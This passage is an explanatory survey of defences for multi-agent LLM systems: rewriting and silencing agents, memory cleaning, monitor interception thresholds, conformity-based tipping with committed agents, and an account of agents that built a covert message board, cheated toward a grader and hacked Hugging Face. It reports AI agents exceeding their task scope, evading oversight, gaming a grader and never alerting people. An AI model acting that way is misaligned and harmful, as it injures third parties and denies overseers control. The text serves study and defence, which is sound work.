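| Attack | GPT-4o-mini, without and with INFA-Guard | Qwen3-235B, without and with INFA-Guard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misleading prompts, common sense | 59.3% → 23.3% | 79.3% → 13.4% |
| Misleading prompts, general knowledge | 41.0% → 15.0% | 58.3% → 20.0% |
| Misleading prompts, mathematics | 18.0% → 6.7% | 11.0% → 3.3% |
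| Misuse of a tool | 67.5% → 2.1% | 14.3% → 3.7% |
| False material in memory | 38.3% → 6.1% | 44.0% → 8.7% |

G-Safeguard, which cuts suspicious agents' links without rewriting anything, did equally well in mathematics with both models. With GPT-4o-mini, it was much weaker against tool misuse (13.1%) and false memories (18.0%). With Qwen3-235B, a system that restricts what each agent can read outperformed INFA-Guard on tool misuse, reducing it to 0.3%.

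Some of the improvement may have come from the rewriting model solving problems for the infected agents, rather than from stopping the spread. The rewriter was GPT-4o, which is more capable than GPT-4o-mini, and it was instructed to "give the correct answer" as well as to remove harmful content. That ability would not help with D's proposal, because closing complaints unread is not a wrong answer to a factual question. The rewriter would need instructions about how the company wants its customers treated.

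INFA-Guard used only about 7% more input tokens and 9% more output tokens than an undefended group. An Inspector like the one in the GUARDIAN tests, which checks every message, used 227% more input tokens. The Inspector reduced wrong answers to the common-sense questions from 59.3% to 26.9% with GPT-4o-mini, but only from 79.3% to 76.3% with Qwen3-235B. Rewriting selected replies therefore used fewer input tokens and was more effective in these tests. But Zhou, Lu and colleagues report no results for groups without an attacker, so it is unknown how much harm comes from replacing an innocent agent or rewriting a sound reply.

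An operator can also silence an agent without removing it. *Before Agents Speak* (2026) describes software that cuts the outgoing links of the agent it rates riskiest, so that the agent can still read the conversation but the others don't see its replies. Another version changes the agent's system prompt to make it a cautious checker of the others' work. Silencing D would protect A and C from its posts, but D could still close its own customers' complaints.

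Whoever rewrites a conversation must also decide what to remove. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) had a model with weakened safety training do the first steps of a harmful job and prepare a harmful tool call. They then gave the record to the next agent with the single instruction "Continue". Four models carried out the harmful action in 40% to 95% of twenty scenarios, compared with at most 5% when they had a legitimate task.

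The researchers then cut the record off at earlier points. A small version of GLM-5.3 caused harm in 6 of the 22 cases where the remaining text included a complete tool call, and in none of the 38 where it did not. DeepSeek V4 Flash caused no harm with any shortened record, though it mostly stalled instead of doing the job safely. The samples are small, but the results suggest that a rewrite should remove any action that is ready to carry out, even if the discussion around it stays. In the company's chat, such an action might be a list of complaints that D had already marked for closing.

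### Cleaning an agent's memory

Harmful material can also stay in an agent's memory and influence later conversations. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (Ma, Yang and Zhang, 2026) studied an image designed to make agents repeatedly select it, produce harmful output and pass it on. Groups of 128 agents chatted in random pairs, and each agent kept an album of ten images. Without a defence, the image had infected every agent at least once within 24 rounds.

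In this defence, each agent privately rehearses its next conversations while playing several characters. A healthy agent chooses varied images and gives varied answers, but an infected one keeps repeating the same ones. If the agent's behaviour has just changed suddenly, the software deletes the newest image and chat record. Otherwise, it repeatedly splits the album in half and tests each part to narrow down where the harmful image is.

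This kept the share of agents that ever caught the image to 5.5% or less, but it also wrongly flagged about 6% to 7% of healthy agents and took twice as long. In a separate test, the cleaning step removed 97.7% of the harmful images and kept 80.6% of the harmless ones. The method relies on the planted image making an agent repetitive, so it might miss an agent that has become hostile and shows it in many different ways.

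### How many messages an operator has to stop

Every monitor misses some messages, but the spread of hostility can still die out. Suppose each hostile message turns three other agents hostile on average, and each of them then sends one hostile message. One message leads to 3 newly hostile agents, then 9, then 27. If the operator intercepts a share *c* of the messages, the average falls to 3(1 − *c*). The spread dies out when this average is below 1, so the operator has to intercept more than two thirds of the messages.

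If the operator stops half of the messages, each hostile agent still turns 1.5 others on average, and the hostility grows. If the operator stops 80%, the average falls to 0.6, and one hostile agent leads to an expected total of 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 hostile agents, including itself. In Gosmar and Dahl's tests, Gemma 4 caught well over two thirds of attacks, which would be enough to keep the average below one if it did as well with hostile messages. Qwen3 8B barely passed two thirds, even with adjusted thresholds.

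Wu and colleagues express the same idea as *R*<sub>0</sub> = *dq*. Here *d* is the average number of agents that receive harmful material from one affected agent before it recovers or someone stops it, and *q* is the probability that a recipient acts on it. The spread can grow when *R*<sub>0</sub> is above 1. Because *d* depends on how long an affected agent stays active, stopping it in half the time helps as much as intercepting half of its messages. Ma and colleagues' model for pairs of agents has a similar threshold. The infection grows if the chance of catching it from an infected partner is more than twice the chance that an infected agent recovers in a given round. The factor of two arises because an image passes only from the agent that asks to the agent that answers.

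These calculations assume a large group in which each message acts independently. Neither condition holds in D's group chat, because D has only three colleagues and they all read the same post. A single post that gets past the monitor could turn all three at once, so the two-thirds rule would not have protected them.

Another problem is that the calculation gives every message the same effect. In the Check Point experiment, the agent broke the rule more often when more of its teammates had changed their minds, so an agent that resists the first hostile message may give in to the fifth. An interception rate that is high enough at the start can become too low once several agents have turned hostile. Old posts on a message board make this worse, because they keep reaching new readers.

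A monitor's misses are also unlikely to be random. Suppose it catches the 80% of messages that are openly hostile but misses the 20% that present neglect of customers as efficiency. Agents that copy the missed messages will produce more that the monitor can't detect, and each of these will still turn three agents.

Finally, stopping messages does little if the agents became hostile for a shared reason, such as a badly written system prompt. The agents may also have another way to reach each other. Yang and colleagues warn that closing one path does not protect a group if another remains open, and agents sometimes reopen a closed channel themselves.

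### Planted attackers and ordinary agents

Most research on these interventions concerns deliberate attacks. Yang and colleagues examined 44 works that evaluate the security of agent groups and found that 42 test an attack or failure. A malicious agent within the group is among the most common scenarios. Researchers tested SAIGuard, INFA-Guard and the defence against harmful images on material they had planted, and usually measured success by whether the agents gave the right answer or refused to misuse a tool.

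Hostility that grows among ordinary agents may have no single source. If B complains about a rude customer, D agrees in stronger terms and B then goes further, each has influenced the other. INFA-Guard would look for an attacker to replace, but neither agent is one. If the same instructions made both hostile, a replacement with those instructions could turn hostile too. SAIGuard would compare their messages with earlier conversations it had learned to classify as harmless. If the operator updated those examples while the tone was slowly worsening, the system could start to treat the hostility as normal.

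Of the experiments described here, Zhu's comes closest to the ordinary case, because the coordinators wrote the bad advice themselves while trying to complete the task. Claude Sonnet 5 never recommended skipping the check in 240 conversations, while the other three models did so in 25% to 34% of theirs. But this advice was careless, with no sign of ill will, and the executor read it only once. One agent's carelessness therefore could not encourage another's over many rounds, which is how hostility would have to grow in a group without an attacker.

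## Placing corrective agents in the group

When hostility has no single source to block or replace, an operator could change who takes part. The electricity company, for example, might add agents to the chat that keep saying every complaint must be read. Because of conformity, these agents may only have to make the good position look common enough, without winning an argument.

A committed agent is a participant that keeps its position whatever the others say. The tipping point is the share of committed agents above which the whole group switches to their position. Most research treats tipping points as a weakness that attackers could exploit, but an operator could in principle use them too, by adding enough committed agents to turn the group away from harmful coordination.

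### How a majority can override the agents' own bias

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly agents follow a majority. They used nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, most of them political and a few trivial, such as cats or dogs. In the main experiments, 50 agents ran on the same model. The software picked one agent at a time, showed it the current opinion of every other agent, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agents gave no reasons. They had no memory, so they did not know which opinion they had held before.

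A single number describes the state of such a group:

*m* = (*N*<sub>a</sub> − *N*<sub>b</sub>)/*N*,

where *N*<sub>a</sub> agents support the first opinion, *N*<sub>b</sub> support the second, and *N* is the total. It is 1 when everyone supports the first opinion, −1 when everyone supports the second, and 0 when the group is evenly split. For almost all models and pairs, the probability that an agent chose the first opinion closely followed one formula:

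P(*m*) = ½{tanh[β(*m* + *h*)] + 1}.

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1, so P rises from 0 to 1. The number β measures conformity. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and its choice depends more sharply on the majority as β increases. The number *h* measures the model's own bias, toward the first opinion if *h* is positive and toward the second if it is negative.

Suppose the first opinion is the good position, β is 2 and *h* is 0.1. In an evenly split group, an agent chooses the good position 60% of the time. If three quarters of the group hold the bad position, so that *m* = −0.5, it does so only 17% of the time.

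The formula also shows when a group can get stuck. If all the agents choose while the group is in state *m*, the average new state is 2P(*m*) − 1, which equals tanh[β(*m* + *h*)]. Apart from chance movements, the group therefore stays where it is when

*m* = tanh[β(*m* + *h*)].

If β is 1 or less, only one value of *m* solves this equation, and it lies on the side the agents are biased towards. If β is above 1 and the bias is weak, there are three solutions. Two are large, stable majorities, one for each position. The third lies between them and is unstable, because a small shift in either direction grows. A group that starts with a large enough majority against its bias will therefore keep a majority against it.

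A stronger bias brings this stuck state and the unstable one closer together until they merge and disappear. Where they merge, the curve just touches the line *m*, so its slope, β(1 − *m*²), is 1. This gives |*m*| = √(1 − 1/β), and putting that back into the equation gives the strongest bias that a majority can override:

*h*<sub>c</sub> = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. The limit is about 0.27 for β = 2 and 0.43 for β = 3, so more conformist agents can stay stuck against a stronger bias.

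De Marzo and colleagues tested this by starting groups with 95% of the agents on the side opposed to their bias. They ran 20 opinion pairs per model, ten times each, and the formula correctly separated the groups that stayed stuck from those that recovered. Groups could get stuck on more than 60% of the pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with a Gemini model and about 30% with GPT-5 mini. Rewording the prompt kept the S-shaped curve but shifted β and *h* somewhat, which could decide whether a group gets stuck on some pairs.

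### How many committed agents it takes

Now suppose that 50 ordinary agents are stuck in the bad position and the operator adds *N*<sub>s</sub> agents committed to the good one. The ordinary agents cannot tell them apart from the others, so they respond to the pooled opinion of everyone, *m*<sub>tot</sub>. If *z* = *N*<sub>s</sub>/*N* is the number of committed agents per ordinary agent, the group stays where it is when

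*m*<sub>tot</sub> = tanh[β(*m*<sub>tot</sub> + *h*)] + *z*(1 − *m*<sub>tot</sub>).

The last term pulls the pooled opinion towards the good position. As *z* grows, the stuck state again approaches the unstable one, and they merge when

*z*<sub>c</sub> = β{1 − tanh²[β(*m*<sub>c</sub> + *h*)]} − 1,

where *m*<sub>c</sub> is the pooled opinion at that point. Solving the two equations together for β = 2 and *h* = 0.1 gives *z*<sub>c</sub> ≈ 0.109, or 5.5 committed agents for 50 ordinary ones, so the operator needs six.

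With five corrective agents, the group settles into a state where about six of the 50 ordinary agents support the good position at any time. With a sixth, that state no longer exists, and each agent that switches to the good position makes the next switch more likely, until nearly all have switched. The table shows the same calculation for other biases, all with β = 2.

| Bias of the ordinary agents | Committed agents needed for 50 ordinary ones | After the committed agents leave |
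| --- | --- | --- |
| Strongly for the good position (*h* = 0.3) | 0 | Group stays good |
| For the good position (*h* = 0.1) | 6 | Group stays good |
| None (*h* = 0) | 10 | Group stays good |
| Against the good position (*h* = −0.1) | 15 | Group stays good, but less securely |
| Strongly against it (*h* = −0.3) | 27 | Group returns to the bad position |

The group can stay switched after the corrective agents leave because the ordinary agents now see one another as the majority. With *h* = 0.1, about 49 of the 50 ordinary agents still hold the good position after the six corrective agents leave. When the bias favors the bad position instead, only conformity keeps the group in the good one. With *h* = −0.1, an attacker could then use six agents to reverse a switch that took fifteen corrective agents.

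De Marzo and colleagues observed both outcomes. When they added 35 committed agents to a group of 50 considering whether to classify people by gender identity or biological sex, the group changed its opinion and kept the new one after the committed agents left. On renewable energy, even 225 committed agents changed the opinion of 50 ordinary ones only while the committed agents were present. In further experiments, the researchers gradually varied how many committed agents there were and which side they took, and the groups tipped close to where the formula predicted. In some cases, fewer than one committed agent for every ten ordinary ones was enough to tip the group.

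The paper presents the use of committed agents as an attack. Using them to correct a group is an inference, because none of the experiments tried to turn a hostile group friendly. The gradual experiments give the inference some support, since they tipped groups in both directions, including back towards their own bias. But the agents were choosing between two labels. Treating customers decently involves many decisions, and a group can endorse it in the chat without doing it.

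The calculation also assumes that agents have no memory, so they choose afresh each time and have no earlier decision to defend. B, however, has already agreed with D and may have closed complaints because of that agreement. That history stays in B's context and could make B harder to persuade. The calculation ignores chance as well. A group of 50 could switch by chance with fewer helpers than the table lists, or switch back later. For the company's four agents, chance matters so much that the exact threshold means little.

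The agents responded to the opinions they saw rather than to how many agents held them, so De Marzo and colleagues warn that a minority could tip a group by posting more often than everyone else. Corrective agents could do the same where members read a stream of messages instead of a list of names. An operator could also show the agents a false tally without adding any corrective agents, but agents that found out might stop trusting the channel.

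### Why some positions are harder to restore

The number of committed agents an operator needs depends on the position the group holds and the one the operator wants it to adopt. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a game in which two agents at a time each choose a word without seeing the other's choice. Each gains 100 points if the words match and loses 50 if they don't. Unlike the agents in the opinion experiments, these agents remember their last three encounters. A large group normally settles on one word, and committed agents then try to replace it by always using another.

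The researchers calculated tipping points for very large groups from the models' responses and checked the method against simulations. With a DeepSeek model, committed agents making up 3% of the group could replace one emotion word with another, but the reverse change took more than 63%. Some words were replaced without any committed agents, while others could not be replaced by any number of them. All the words earned the same points, so these differences came from the models' tendencies.

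An operator may therefore need more agents to restore a good position than it took to lose it. If D alone was enough to change the group's position in the company's chat, one well-behaved agent may not be enough to change it back.

If agents will not move directly from one word to another, committed agents may be able to lead them to a third word first and then to the target. Flint and colleagues suggest that a defender could use such a detour to lead a group out of an undesirable state. The company might first get its agents to read the opening lines of each complaint, and later ask them to read the whole complaint. But fewer than 10% of routes through a single intermediate word reduced the total number of committed agents needed. A group can also get stuck at the intermediate word.

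Withdrawing the committed agents too early is another risk. In games with three words, these agents could often stop once the group could finish the change without them. This shortened their work in 66% to 84% of cases where a direct change was possible, but badly timed withdrawal let the third word take over in 3% to 13% of cases. The company would therefore need to check its own agents after the helpers leave, in case those agents drop D's proposal and settle on a different shortcut.

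### What changes with the size of the group

Larger groups may be somewhat harder to correct. De Marzo and colleagues repeated their measurements with 20 to 500 agents and found that conformity stayed the same or rose with group size, while bias tended to weaken. They suggest that a longer list of other agents' opinions reduces the influence of the model's own preference. If that preference was for the good position, the operator needs more helpers. In the table above, reducing *h* from 0.1 to 0 raises the number needed from 6 to 10 for every 50 ordinary agents.

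Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, used the word game to examine how groups first reach agreement. They tested four models on eleven pairs of words, with agents that remembered five encounters. In small groups, whichever word gained an early lead by chance usually won. As groups grew, the same word in a pair won more often. For one pair with GPT-4o, the favoured word won 60% of games with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with 100 and all games with 1,000.

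This suggests that a corrective agent in a small group can strongly influence the outcome by speaking early, before the others have settled. In a large group, an early lead would probably fade unless it matched what the agents already tended towards. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words, so no general rule defines a large group.

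A single agent's preferences also poorly predict what a group will choose. Some groups strengthened the preference their members started with, and others developed one that no member had shown. With one pair of words, individual Llama agents preferred one word, but groups of six or more settled on the other. To learn whether a group's bias will help or hinder corrective agents, an operator therefore has to measure it in a group of the intended size. These findings concern preferences between harmless words.

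### When corrective agents have to hold a conversation

In all these experiments, software fixed the committed agents' answers. In a real conversation, a corrective agent would normally be a language model itself, and the other agents could influence it. *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026), whose title uses the medical term for harm caused by treatment, examines groups in which some agents had instructions to protect others. It reports four studies with 1,584 simulated conversations in 16 languages. The abstract describes all four as preregistered, meaning that the predictions were recorded before the data were collected, but the first was exploratory.

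Each conversation had ten agents and lasted 15 turns. The agents played people living in a residential facility for a week under an authority figure. The scripted events began with minor friction and moved on to sexual pressure, punishment of those who resisted, exclusion and enforced silence. Some agents' system prompts began with about 200 tokens of extra instructions to refuse to take part in coercion, protect vulnerable people and keep to their ethics under pressure. The other agents did not know who had these instructions.

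Fukui scored each conversation with a Collective Pathology Index, on which higher is worse:

CPI = *z*(monologue) + *z*(sexual) − *z*(protective).

The three parts are the shares of messages that contained private thoughts, sexual words and protective words. Here *z* has its usual statistical meaning, the distance from the average in standard deviations. A score of zero is therefore typical, not harmless, and the levels in two languages can't be compared directly. In the first study, with Llama 3.3 70B, the average scores were:

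| Agents with protective instructions | English | Japanese |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 of 10 | +1.27 | −0.52 |
| 2 of 10 | +0.32 | −0.34 |
| 5 of 10 | +0.10 | +0.20 |
| 8 of 10 | −0.39 | +0.25 |
| 10 of 10 | −1.22 | +1.00 |

In English, the index improved with every increase in the number of instructed agents, and the first two agents brought the largest gain. This is Fukui's most encouraging result for the idea that a small minority can help a group. In Japanese, the index got worse as the number rose. This effect was smaller and less certain. A difference at least as large as the one between the lowest and highest numbers of instructed agents would arise by chance 3.8% of the time.

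Fukui attributes the reversal to the form the protective messages took. About 89% of those in Japanese appealed to group harmony, with lines such as "let's all support each other", compared with 41% in English. English-speaking agents more often defended a particular person or objected to a particular act. A general appeal can sound caring without challenging the person applying the pressure. But the Japanese share was 89% even in groups without the protective instructions, so the instructions did not create this pattern.

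The second study repeated the experiment in 16 languages. When all ten agents had the instructions, the index fell in eight languages and rose in the other eight, which included Dutch, Italian and French. The overall rise across those last eight was too small to distinguish from no effect, so the study is stronger evidence that the instructions failed to help in some languages than that they did harm.

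### Two corrective agents among ten

The third study came closest to placing corrective agents in a group. Two of ten Japanese-speaking agents had an extra instruction to address people by name and respond to what each person needed. Therapists use this technique when a group hides behind general statements. The other eight agents did not pick up the habit. Across the whole group, words about everyone outnumbered words about individuals by 113 to 1, nearly the same ratio as in a comparison group without the instruction. The two agents also kept talking like the rest, and 83% of their protective messages appealed to harmony.

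The corrective agents also had the worst scores in the group, averaging +1.74 on the index compared with +0.14 for the other eight. A gap this large would arise by chance 5.4% of the time, just above the usual 5% limit for statistical significance. Fukui concludes that the group absorbed the corrective agents and that the treatment itself produced the harm.

Almost nine tenths of that gap in CPI came from monologue, the agents' private thoughts. Fukui also calculated a second index, which adds protective messages and subtracts sexual ones, where CPI does the opposite. Averaging the two indices cancels the protective and sexual messages and leaves the monologue score, which was about 1.69 for the two corrective agents and 0.27 for the others. Fukui interprets monologue as withdrawal from the group, like that of a patient who stops contributing to therapy. It could also mean that an agent was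 working out how to respond, which would not be harmful.

The same problem affects the comparison between languages. The languages where the index rose and those where it fell differed clearly in monologue but not significantly in sexual or protective language. Counting keywords also raises the sexual score when an agent names a sexual act to object to it. When all ten Japanese-speaking agents were instructed to address individuals, their monologue rose, but their balance of protective to sexual language improved slightly. The share that refused an order to be silent also rose, from 38% to 63%.

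The other eight agents in the group with two corrective agents already had the standard protective instructions, so the correction was not tested on a badly behaved group. In the comparison group with two protective agents, the other eight had no protective instructions, so a difference between the groups can't be attributed to the extra instruction alone. Fukui also ran the version with two corrective agents in English and interpreted its average score of exactly zero as showing that the correction did neither good nor harm. That zero is probably an artefact, because this was the only English condition in this part of the study, and scores compared with their own average always average zero.

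The fourth study tested two other models. In English, the protective instructions clearly improved the index with GPT-4o-mini. They also appeared to improve it with Qwen3-Next-80B, but that change could have been due to chance. In Japanese, neither model got worse, so the harm appeared only with Llama. But in this study the instructions also failed to increase protective language by the 20% that Fukui had set as a check, so it is unclear how they influenced these models.

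The protective instructions were always in English, whatever language the agents spoke. Fukui acknowledges that the Japanese result might come from using English instructions in a Japanese conversation, and no group received the standard instructions in Japanese. A company whose agents speak Japanese should test its corrective agents in Japanese, with Japanese instructions, before relying on results in English.

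All these instructions were in place from the first turn, so the experiments tested the effect of who was in the group, not what happens when an agent joins after the group has gone wrong. Live messages can have different effects from standing instructions. Repeated prompts, for example, made IBM's agents more Machiavellian. An agent that joins the electricity company's chat after D's post could respond to that post directly and name the customers it affects, which a general instruction to protect people does not ensure.

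The conformity calculation also depends on committed agents, which always give the same answer, and Fukui's agents were not committed in this way. An agent instructed to be protective still chooses its own words and may drift towards the group's way of talking. An operator could use ordinary software to fix the corrective agent's position and let the model choose only the wording. The agent would then keep voting to read every complaint, even if it started to sound like the other agents. No experiment here has tested this design.

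### Where in the network to act

In a group chat, every member reads every message, so an agent's position doesn't matter. Larger systems usually have a few agents that communicate with many others and many agents that communicate with only a few. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) tested how much position matters. It used four models' responses to the word game to simulate groups of 10,000 agents on different networks, with every group starting in agreement on one word.

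On the most uneven network, the median share of committed agents needed to change the group's word was 3% when they occupied the best-connected positions, 16% when the researchers placed them at random, and 35% when they occupied the least connected positions. The differences were smaller on a network where most agents had similar numbers of links, with shares of 6%, 13% and 15% respectively. In every condition, placing committed agents in the best-connected positions required no more of them than the other placements did.

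Passaro and colleagues describe this as an attack, but it also suggests where to place corrective agents. A coordinator that exchanges messages with hundreds of workers would be a better choice than a worker at the edge. Taking over the coordinator would also do the most damage, so it needs the most protection. The simulated agents remembered only five encounters and chose between two words. The share of committed agents needed to change the group's word varied widely around these medians, and in a few cases every agent had to be committed.

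An operator can also act on the agents that spread hostile material instead of adding better-behaved ones. Huang (2026) compared several such measures in *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents*. The simulations started from three hateful posts that people had spread on the social network Bluesky, plus a harmless one about entertainment. Each agent stood in for a real user, with a profile of the user's community, opinions and past engagement with toxic material. GPT-4o-mini estimated the probability that this user would repost the message, and the software then used that probability to determine at random whether the agent reposted it.

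Huang removed the 10% of users who had engaged most with toxic material, whom the paper calls amplifiers. On the two networks where users followed one another fairly densely, the hateful posts spread 7.5% and 12.9% less. Removing these users also reduced the spread of the harmless post by 5.7%. This was the best trade-off among the measures tested, but a modest one. Removing a tenth of the users at random might also reduce the spread by about a tenth, because those users could no longer repost.

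On the third network, removing the amplifiers made the hateful post spread further. About half of that network's users had no links to anyone else, so the post had few paths to spread along in the simulation, and chance may have played a large part. Huang recommends checking how dense a network is before removing anyone. An operator of AI agents could do this from its message logs, which record who writes to whom.

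The other measures either did little or also affected harmless posts. Holding a post back for up to half an hour reduced hateful activity by less than 1.5%. A six-hour delay reduced it by 42%, but also reduced activity on the harmless post by 13%. Stopping reposts after the first step reduced the spread of the harmless post by 74% but that of the hateful posts by only 11.7%, because most people reposted the hateful posts directly from the original author.

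Warning labels, the measure most like a corrective message, often increased the spread of the hateful post. Huang added a platform notice to what the simulated users read, testing five wordings in three positions. On the sparse network, the post spread 29% to 48% further with all 15 combinations. On one of the two dense networks, it spread at least 1% further with ten of them, and on the other its spread hardly changed.

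Huang links this to the "implied truth" effect, in which warnings on some false headlines make people more inclined to believe the ones without warnings. That does not quite fit, since the post that spread here was the one with the warning. GPT-4o-mini may instead have predicted that hostile users would repost a message in defiance of the platform. That would be a prediction about people, and the paper did not test whether AI agents working together would react the same way. The company could find out by showing D's post with a warning to some copies of its agents and without one to others, then counting how many in each group repeat the proposal.

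## What people can do, and how fast

A corrective message, a block or an extra participant can only help if someone puts it in place before the agents act. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face while coordinating on a message board they had improvised. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of AI agents mounting an attack without authorisation. People had erased an earlier version of the board, but a new one appeared two days later.

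### The message board that came back

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone on an isolated virtual computer, without internet access. But the agents could all fetch software packages from one internal store, where agents in earlier training runs had begun leaving one another notes in May. In the first note, an agent asked for a missing file.

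Staff had several chances to act. An internal team saw an agent using the message board in late May. On 27 June, an alarm led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the store as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic made the store unavailable. Investigators found a break-in the next day, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt store running on 6 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the rebuild cleared the message board only as a side effect, because the people leading the response did not yet know about the board or see why it mattered.

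OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the next afternoon agents had a new board. That evening, an agent that had found its task impossible asked for help and so started another board, which became the main one. Wijk and colleagues counted 53 agents and 1,188 messages on it after three hours. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

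Wiping the board removed the messages but not the agents' reasons for writing them. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. Rebuilding the store also could not undo the agents' habit of using such boards. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board was in use, and OpenAI found that this training had reinforced communication through improvised channels.

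### Why hundreds of agents joined

The attack grew out of an attempt to cheat. The agents had worked out the answers within hours, but they believed that an automated grader would read their records and reject any answer found improperly. They hoped to find information about this grader at Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers days earlier, and the attack did not improve their scores.

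Early on 11 July, one agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems. The share of agents on the board that took part then climbed from about 20% to more than 90%. In the busiest hour, 100 agents joined in. Agents that found the board during this period usually joined in very soon afterwards.

Wijk and colleagues used analysis agents to label the motives of those 100 agents, each of which could have several. Nearly all (97) wanted information about the grader or access to it, another agent had assigned 25 to the attack, and 21 expressed a wish to help their peers or the group. Wijk and colleagues considered the analysis agents unreliable and did not check their labels closely.

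The agents often wrote that their actions were out of scope, and the investigators found none that had concluded hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent acknowledged that the attack went beyond the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another decided that the activity was malicious and did not take part. A third kept using stolen access but avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines.

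Peers could also talk an agent into acting against its own interests. One agent had promised to run an experiment that would almost certainly ruin its task, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its word, arguing that its task was already lost and that the result would "save hundreds". The reluctant agent apparently went ahead. At Check Point, by contrast, teammates who argued for breaking a rule made an agent less likely to break it. An appeal to a promise the agent has already made may be harder to refuse, but the experiment is only one case.

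### One veto, and no call for help

The investigators describe one objection on the board that clearly changed what an agent did. An agent had gained access to an email account and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to request access. It asked the other agents to approve or veto the email. A second agent vetoed it as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get past security, and the first agent dropped the idea. The second agent seems to be the one that had found the exposed Hugging Face credentials about a day earlier, so an agent could object to one step and still help with the rest.

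Agents also obeyed some of one another's requests to wait. When one of the attack's coordinators asked the group to hold while it prepared its next step, others reasoned that they should respect this and wait for permission. But OpenAI quotes another agent complaining that others had ignored its requests to pause. In another case, when an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face, a second agent replied "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

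No agent alerted a person. Among about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six in which an agent considered it. Some decided that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it. One agent that came across a private key called for urgent containment, but it posted the call on the board instead of alerting a person.

Neither Wijk and colleagues nor OpenAI's technical report mentions any human posts, and the investigators traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to agents. The incident therefore does not show how agents would respond to a corrective message from a person.

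### What ended the attack

Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators identified as the main coordinators. The agents had not been discussing a shared deadline, so Wijk and colleagues think some outside process ended these runs, but they could not establish the cause. Activity fell sharply, and on 13 July Hugging Face locked out the agents that were still active.

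Some of those agents did not realise that anyone had acted against them. One noticed that a service had stopped responding, guessed that it was overloaded, and decided to wait. Another found that its credential no longer worked and posted this on the board. An unexplained lockout can look like a technical fault, which a persistent agent will wait out or try to get around. Telling the agents that Hugging Face had deliberately shut them out would have corrected that misunderstanding, but it might also have prompted them to look for another way in.

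Stopping the agents ended much of the activity, but the board they had built remained, and what they had written could still help later agents. A later group found the board after 13 July and adopted some of its conventions. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in the store and used it to regain administrator access. It was only on 20 July that responders disabled 311 parts of the store that agents had used for messages.

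### Ten messages a minute

From its first message to the end of 13 July, the main board received almost ten messages or files a minute on average. A person reading around the clock would have had about six seconds for each, and many of them make little sense without the earlier discussion. The investigators could study the record afterwards only by having AI agents read most of it, which cost about $400,000 in model use.

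The agents could decide just as quickly. One agent posted a fairly risky plan on the board, said it would go ahead unless someone vetoed it, and waited about 40 seconds. None of the other agents replied in time, and a human supervisor probably wouldn't have either. Most agents joined the attack between 1 and 2 a.m. on a Saturday, San Francisco time, where OpenAI is based. Once the agents could run commands on a Hugging Face server, they took less than 13 hours to gain high-level control over several of Hugging Face's systems.

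People took days to intervene. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected its own data. An alarm about unusual activity reached OpenAI on 19 July, eight days after the first intrusion. Staff began stopping the test runs about five and a half hours later and linked them to the Hugging Face break-in the following day.

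But slowness explains only part of the failure. Responders had found agents using a message board on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, and let the run continue. A faster alarm would not have helped if the people receiving it had also decided to let the run continue.

OpenAI has since set rules for both steps. Monitors now read agents' reasoning and actions during training and testing, and are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concerning sign. For the most serious alarms, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company is also working on software that ends a test if nobody responds.

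Whether an hour is fast enough to respond depends on when the alarm comes. The main board attracted only 53 agents in its first three hours, so a pause one hour after it started would have come before most participants arrived. At the peak on 11 July, another 100 agents would have joined while people were still deciding. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. However, it made that estimate in hindsight, about a case it already understood and had used to improve its monitors.

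### What a person's message might have changed

A post telling the agents that the attack was out of scope would mostly have repeated what they already knew. The ethical concerns they expressed rarely limited what they did, and the task still looked impossible.

A message about the facts might have had more effect, because the agents were acting on a mistaken belief about the grader. One influential coordinator hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the software it had to break into. It seemed to lose interest in the attack when other agents found no such connection. This is weak evidence, because the record of that agent ends soon afterwards and the agent may just have run out of time.

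OpenAI could have told the agents that Hugging Face held nothing that would help them. It could also have said that some tasks might be unsolvable and that reporting this was acceptable, which would have given them a legitimate way to stop. Revealing that the grader did not check how they got their answers would also have removed the reason for the attack, but it would have rewarded the cheating.

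The agents would also have needed a reason to believe the post. Anyone with access to the board could write under any name. On 13 July, after a case of mistaken identity, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically, and nineteen had published keys by the end of that day. An unsigned message from OpenAI could have looked like a trick by another agent. Operators who may need to address their agents this way should give them a way to recognise official messages before the need arises, and could do so in the system prompt.

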